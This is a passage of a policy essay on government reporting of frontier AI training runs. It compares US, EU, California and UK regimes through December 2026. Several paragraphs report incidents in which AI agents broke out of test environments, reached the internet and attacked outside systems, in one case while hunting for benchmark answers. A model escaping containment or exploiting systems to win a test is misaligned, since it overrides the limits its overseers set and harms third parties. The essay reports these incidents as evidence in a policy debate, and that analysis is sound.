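In October 2023, within months of the post, the US government moved to make reporting mandatory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on the training of very large models, the ownership of their weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they used mainly genetic sequence data. The language model in the earlier example would have fallen short of the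 10²⁶ threshold by a factor of more than 80. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting reports every quarter and asking follow-up questions, as Pistillo and Stix describe.

The order required much of what Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the UK to request. But President Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the quarterly rule was still a proposal. A reporting requirement that depends on an executive order may last no longer than a voluntary pilot.

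The EU's duties are in legislation and are harder to undo. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, so the notice can be due before training has finished. Developers of less capable general-purpose models need only keep their evaluation results and hand them over on request. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way of complying with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem.

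The Commission can now fine companies that refuse to report or report falsely, a power the British pilot lacked. It is less able to deal with poor-quality reports. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what it would be. Two companies could therefore both comply and send assessments that officials cannot compare.

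California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, divides information between the public and officials somewhat as Belfield suggests. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* Mulani and Whittlestone would have sent much of this to officials alone. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally, and must not lie about catastrophic risks.

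Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes.

The law remains in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The law did badly in an early test, when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first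 rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that September (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

A legal duty to report covers only what its drafters thought to include. A company that talks to officials regularly might mention an incident the law doesn't cover without being asked, which is a reason to keep a voluntary channel open even where reporting is compulsory.

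### The industry's own agreement

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends formal reports for clearly defined incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in saying so, but Mulani and Whittlestone had the same worry.

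In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. By May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or evaluations. This restriction is a working version of the assurances on use that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but gives no figures.

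Companies will evidently share sensitive material voluntarily when the scope is narrow, the uses are limited and they get something in return. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not cover routine reports of compute or training plans, and no government receives the information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum has had a mandate to build channels to governments since its launch in July 2023. In May 2026, it was still only exploring the idea.

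The voluntary route was not especially quick, either. The Forum's members took 20 months from its launch to reach an agreement. SB 53 went from proposal to enactment in under nine months, according to the dates in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. But Californian legislators had already spent much of 2024 arguing over a tougher bill, which Newsom vetoed.

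## What came of the proposal in the UK?

On 27 October 2023, four months after the post, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide that covered much of the same material. The government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and had encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. The guide, meant to help readers judge those policies, lists nine kinds of safety practice. Under the third, model reporting and information sharing, developers would tell the government about a model before training it, while training it and when deploying it.

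| | Mulani and Whittlestone, June 2023 | Government guide, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before training, periodically during it, before deployment and after | Before training, at each evaluation checkpoint, and at deployment |
| Notice | Ideally a month before training and a month before deployment | No set period |
| Compute | Amount, training time, number and type of chips, network, location, provider | Maximum planned amount, location, provider, and later the compute needed to run the model |
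| Evaluations | All evaluations and results, who took part, and the safeguards during testing | Test plans, predicted dangerous capabilities, results, and the testers' expertise, independence and access |
| Training data | Nothing | A description before training and a detailed one at deployment |
| Safety argument | Nothing | Reasons why the training run is safe enough |
| Incidents | Nothing | Safety and security incidents, and near-misses |
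| Who sees the reports | A small government team | Government in full, the public in summary, other developers and outside experts in part |

The government's guide clarifies what a developer could report about a model's capabilities before training it: evidence from smaller models, plans for later tests and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

They also wanted the developer to argue that its training run was safe enough to go ahead. This is a big change, because a training run report gives officials facts and leaves them to work out whether to worry, which is hard for a team of three. With a written safety argument, the company, which knows more, has to assess the risk, and officials can challenge its reasoning. No company is likely to write that its own run is too dangerous, so the argument is only useful if officials are able to find its flaws.

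The guide is weaker on compute. It leaves out chip-hours, so officials could not check a company's figures by calculating chip utilisation. A developer could report a ceiling of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that needs 1.2 × 10²⁴, and officials could not detect the excess from any other compute figure.

The guide fills the gap on incidents. A developer whose model helped someone carry out a cyberattack would tell officials what happened, when and where, who suffered harm, and how it could have avoided the problem. The developer would also report near-misses.

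Central government bodies, including security agencies and regulators, would receive complete reports and could pass parts of them on. This group is larger than the few trusted officials in Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, and it would include more specialists but also make a leak more likely.

The biggest difference is that the guide did not set anything up. It is presented as a "potential menu", with a warning not to treat it as government policy that anyone must enact. Developers would report to "relevant government authorities", but the government was still considering which ones, so a developer that wanted to cooperate would not have learned from the guide where to send its report. The post specified an office, a staff and a notice period.

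### Did the post influence the guide?

The proposal may well have influenced the guide, but the documents do not prove it. The guide's drafters thank GovAI and CLTR, among others, for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. CLTR had already recommended the pilot to ministers, and Mulani and Whittlestone had interviewed officials from several departments, so somebody involved in the guide very likely knew about the idea.

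However, none of the guide's seven footnotes cites the post. One cites *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung, Whittlestone and others, but only to support a point about how training data can make a model more dangerous. The drafters also thank the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted the law to require much of the same information.

The resemblance could have other explanations. According to the guide, model reporting was one of six practices that many leading companies had already committed to in July 2023. The white paper had raised the idea of reporting by model size in March, before the post was published. Anyone listing in 2023 what a government should know about a large training run would probably have put compute and test results near the top.

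Citations elsewhere provide little further evidence of the proposal's influence. Janjeva and colleagues cite the post, but those colleagues include Mulani and Whittlestone. Heim and colleagues cite it as one of several reporting proposals. Kolt and colleagues thank Mulani but do not cite the post. Belfield discusses the same kinds of information item by item and does not cite it either.

### The AI Safety Institute

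In November 2023, the Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. AISI's main job was to test models itself, and its early access to them depended on voluntary agreements with the developers.

AISI soon had far more expertise than the three-person team the post proposed would have had. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team of researchers, Research Professional News reported. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports as well as access partly because developers could run tests the government could not, and AISI's expertise weakens that reason.

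Access to models was harder to secure, and the same MPs expressed "major concern" that AISI could not get hold of developers' future models. According to Computer Weekly, they were reacting to Politico reports that some companies had not let AISI test models before release, although they had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, Tech Monitor reported. Naming developers is easy and needs no new law, but it would probably happen after a model's release, too late for testing beforehand.

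Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

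It is unclear whether developers also send AISI anything like a training run report. The Seoul commitments give them little reason to, since the commitments mention home governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based in the US.

The US government also influences this access. In October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release, and had then reversed that decision. The Straits Times published Reuters' account of the story as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had no immediate comment from the administration or either company. It is unclear whether the developers had complied with the request or how long it stood.

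Mulani and Whittlestone did not discuss this risk. They worried about whether companies would volunteer, and treated sharing as a matter between the companies and the British government. But a willing company may still stop sharing if its own government objects. Training run reports would face the same pressure, and perhaps more, because national security officials might not want details such as chip counts and locations sent abroad.

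### The promised law

The Labour government, which took office in July 2024, had meanwhile promised to put some of this into law. In its reply to the MPs' report, it agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and that they would put AISI on a statutory footing.

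Even putting AISI on a statutory footing would not necessarily have forced developers to hand over their models. Ministers described the change as a way to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers.

The UK had still not passed the law by the summer of 2026. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to eWeek, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked systems at both companies while looking for the answers to a benchmark. A similar case was reported on 6 August. The security firm Irregular had misconfigured a test, and a Meta model got online and exploited a weakness in an outside service.

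Both incidents happened during testing, so a government that only examines finished models shortly before release could easily miss this kind of danger. The 2023 proposal is slightly better because training run reports would have described the safeguards in place during evaluations, and officials could have asked why a model with hacking skills was so close to the internet. But they would not have learned about a flaw that OpenAI had not found, and the proposal did not require anyone to notify them after the break-in.

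Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest that is relevant to confidential reporting. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information he obtained through ARIA. The same question would have applied to the secondees on the team Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

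Ministers did not commit themselves in September. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach to regulation, and Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

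Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more impatient, calling for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It complained that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but no single body coordinated them. It was mostly concerned with harms from systems already in use, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, which advance notice of training runs would do little to address.

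### The November report

Byrne's committee opened a long-term inquiry with a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The MPs also asked how the four companies worked with AISI, whose director appeared last. The witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes nobody from CLTR. By then the think tank had widened its position, calling in 2024 for the UK to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

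The government had by then proposed new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs said they would assess those protections against the evidence they heard, including on how companies test for safety and report incidents.

They published their first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. They found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. They admired AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when a company and the government disagreed about whether a model was safe.

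The committee listed ten gaps, and the 2023 pilot would have partly filled one or two of them. One is the absence of safety evidence before release. Training run reports would have supplied some of this evidence a month ahead, if the developer chose to take part. Another gap is the lack of controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release. Under the pilot, officials would have known that a training run was coming but had no control over it.

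The MPs also complained that the government had no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The pilot would have left all four gaps open, because it was voluntary, relied on companies' own accounts and could only give advice. It would be a bit unfair to hold this against a pilot, but the wider policy it was meant to inform was still missing three years later.

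The committee wanted targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. It thought each measure would have limits on its own. It also acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, which the UK cannot easily regulate. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control once released. Officials learn nothing about these models from their relationships, voluntary or otherwise, with a few friendly laboratories.

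### Reynolds's objection

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a new law less than three weeks later. On 6 December he told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because the UK might then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also thought no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

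One fear is that companies would stop offering their newest models to British customers. This is possible, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a company would lose less by leaving it. But the company would still lose its British sales, and the same developers already face legal duties in the EU and California. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

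The other fear is that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK created a new regulator. Constantin relays a Guardian report that officials had this worry. The access is clearly valuable. AISI recently found, for instance, that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

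I think this second fear is more serious, and it resembles Mulani and Whittlestone's own reason for keeping their scheme voluntary. But the American request to withhold models came when the UK had no such law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. It is not clear that a law would have solved that problem either, since American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

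Reynolds was also objecting to compulsory testing, which could delay a release. A duty to send officials a report a month before training starts would be much lighter, because the company would not have to wait for approval or hand over a model, and would mostly be writing down things it already knew. His objection might still apply to it, but much less strongly.
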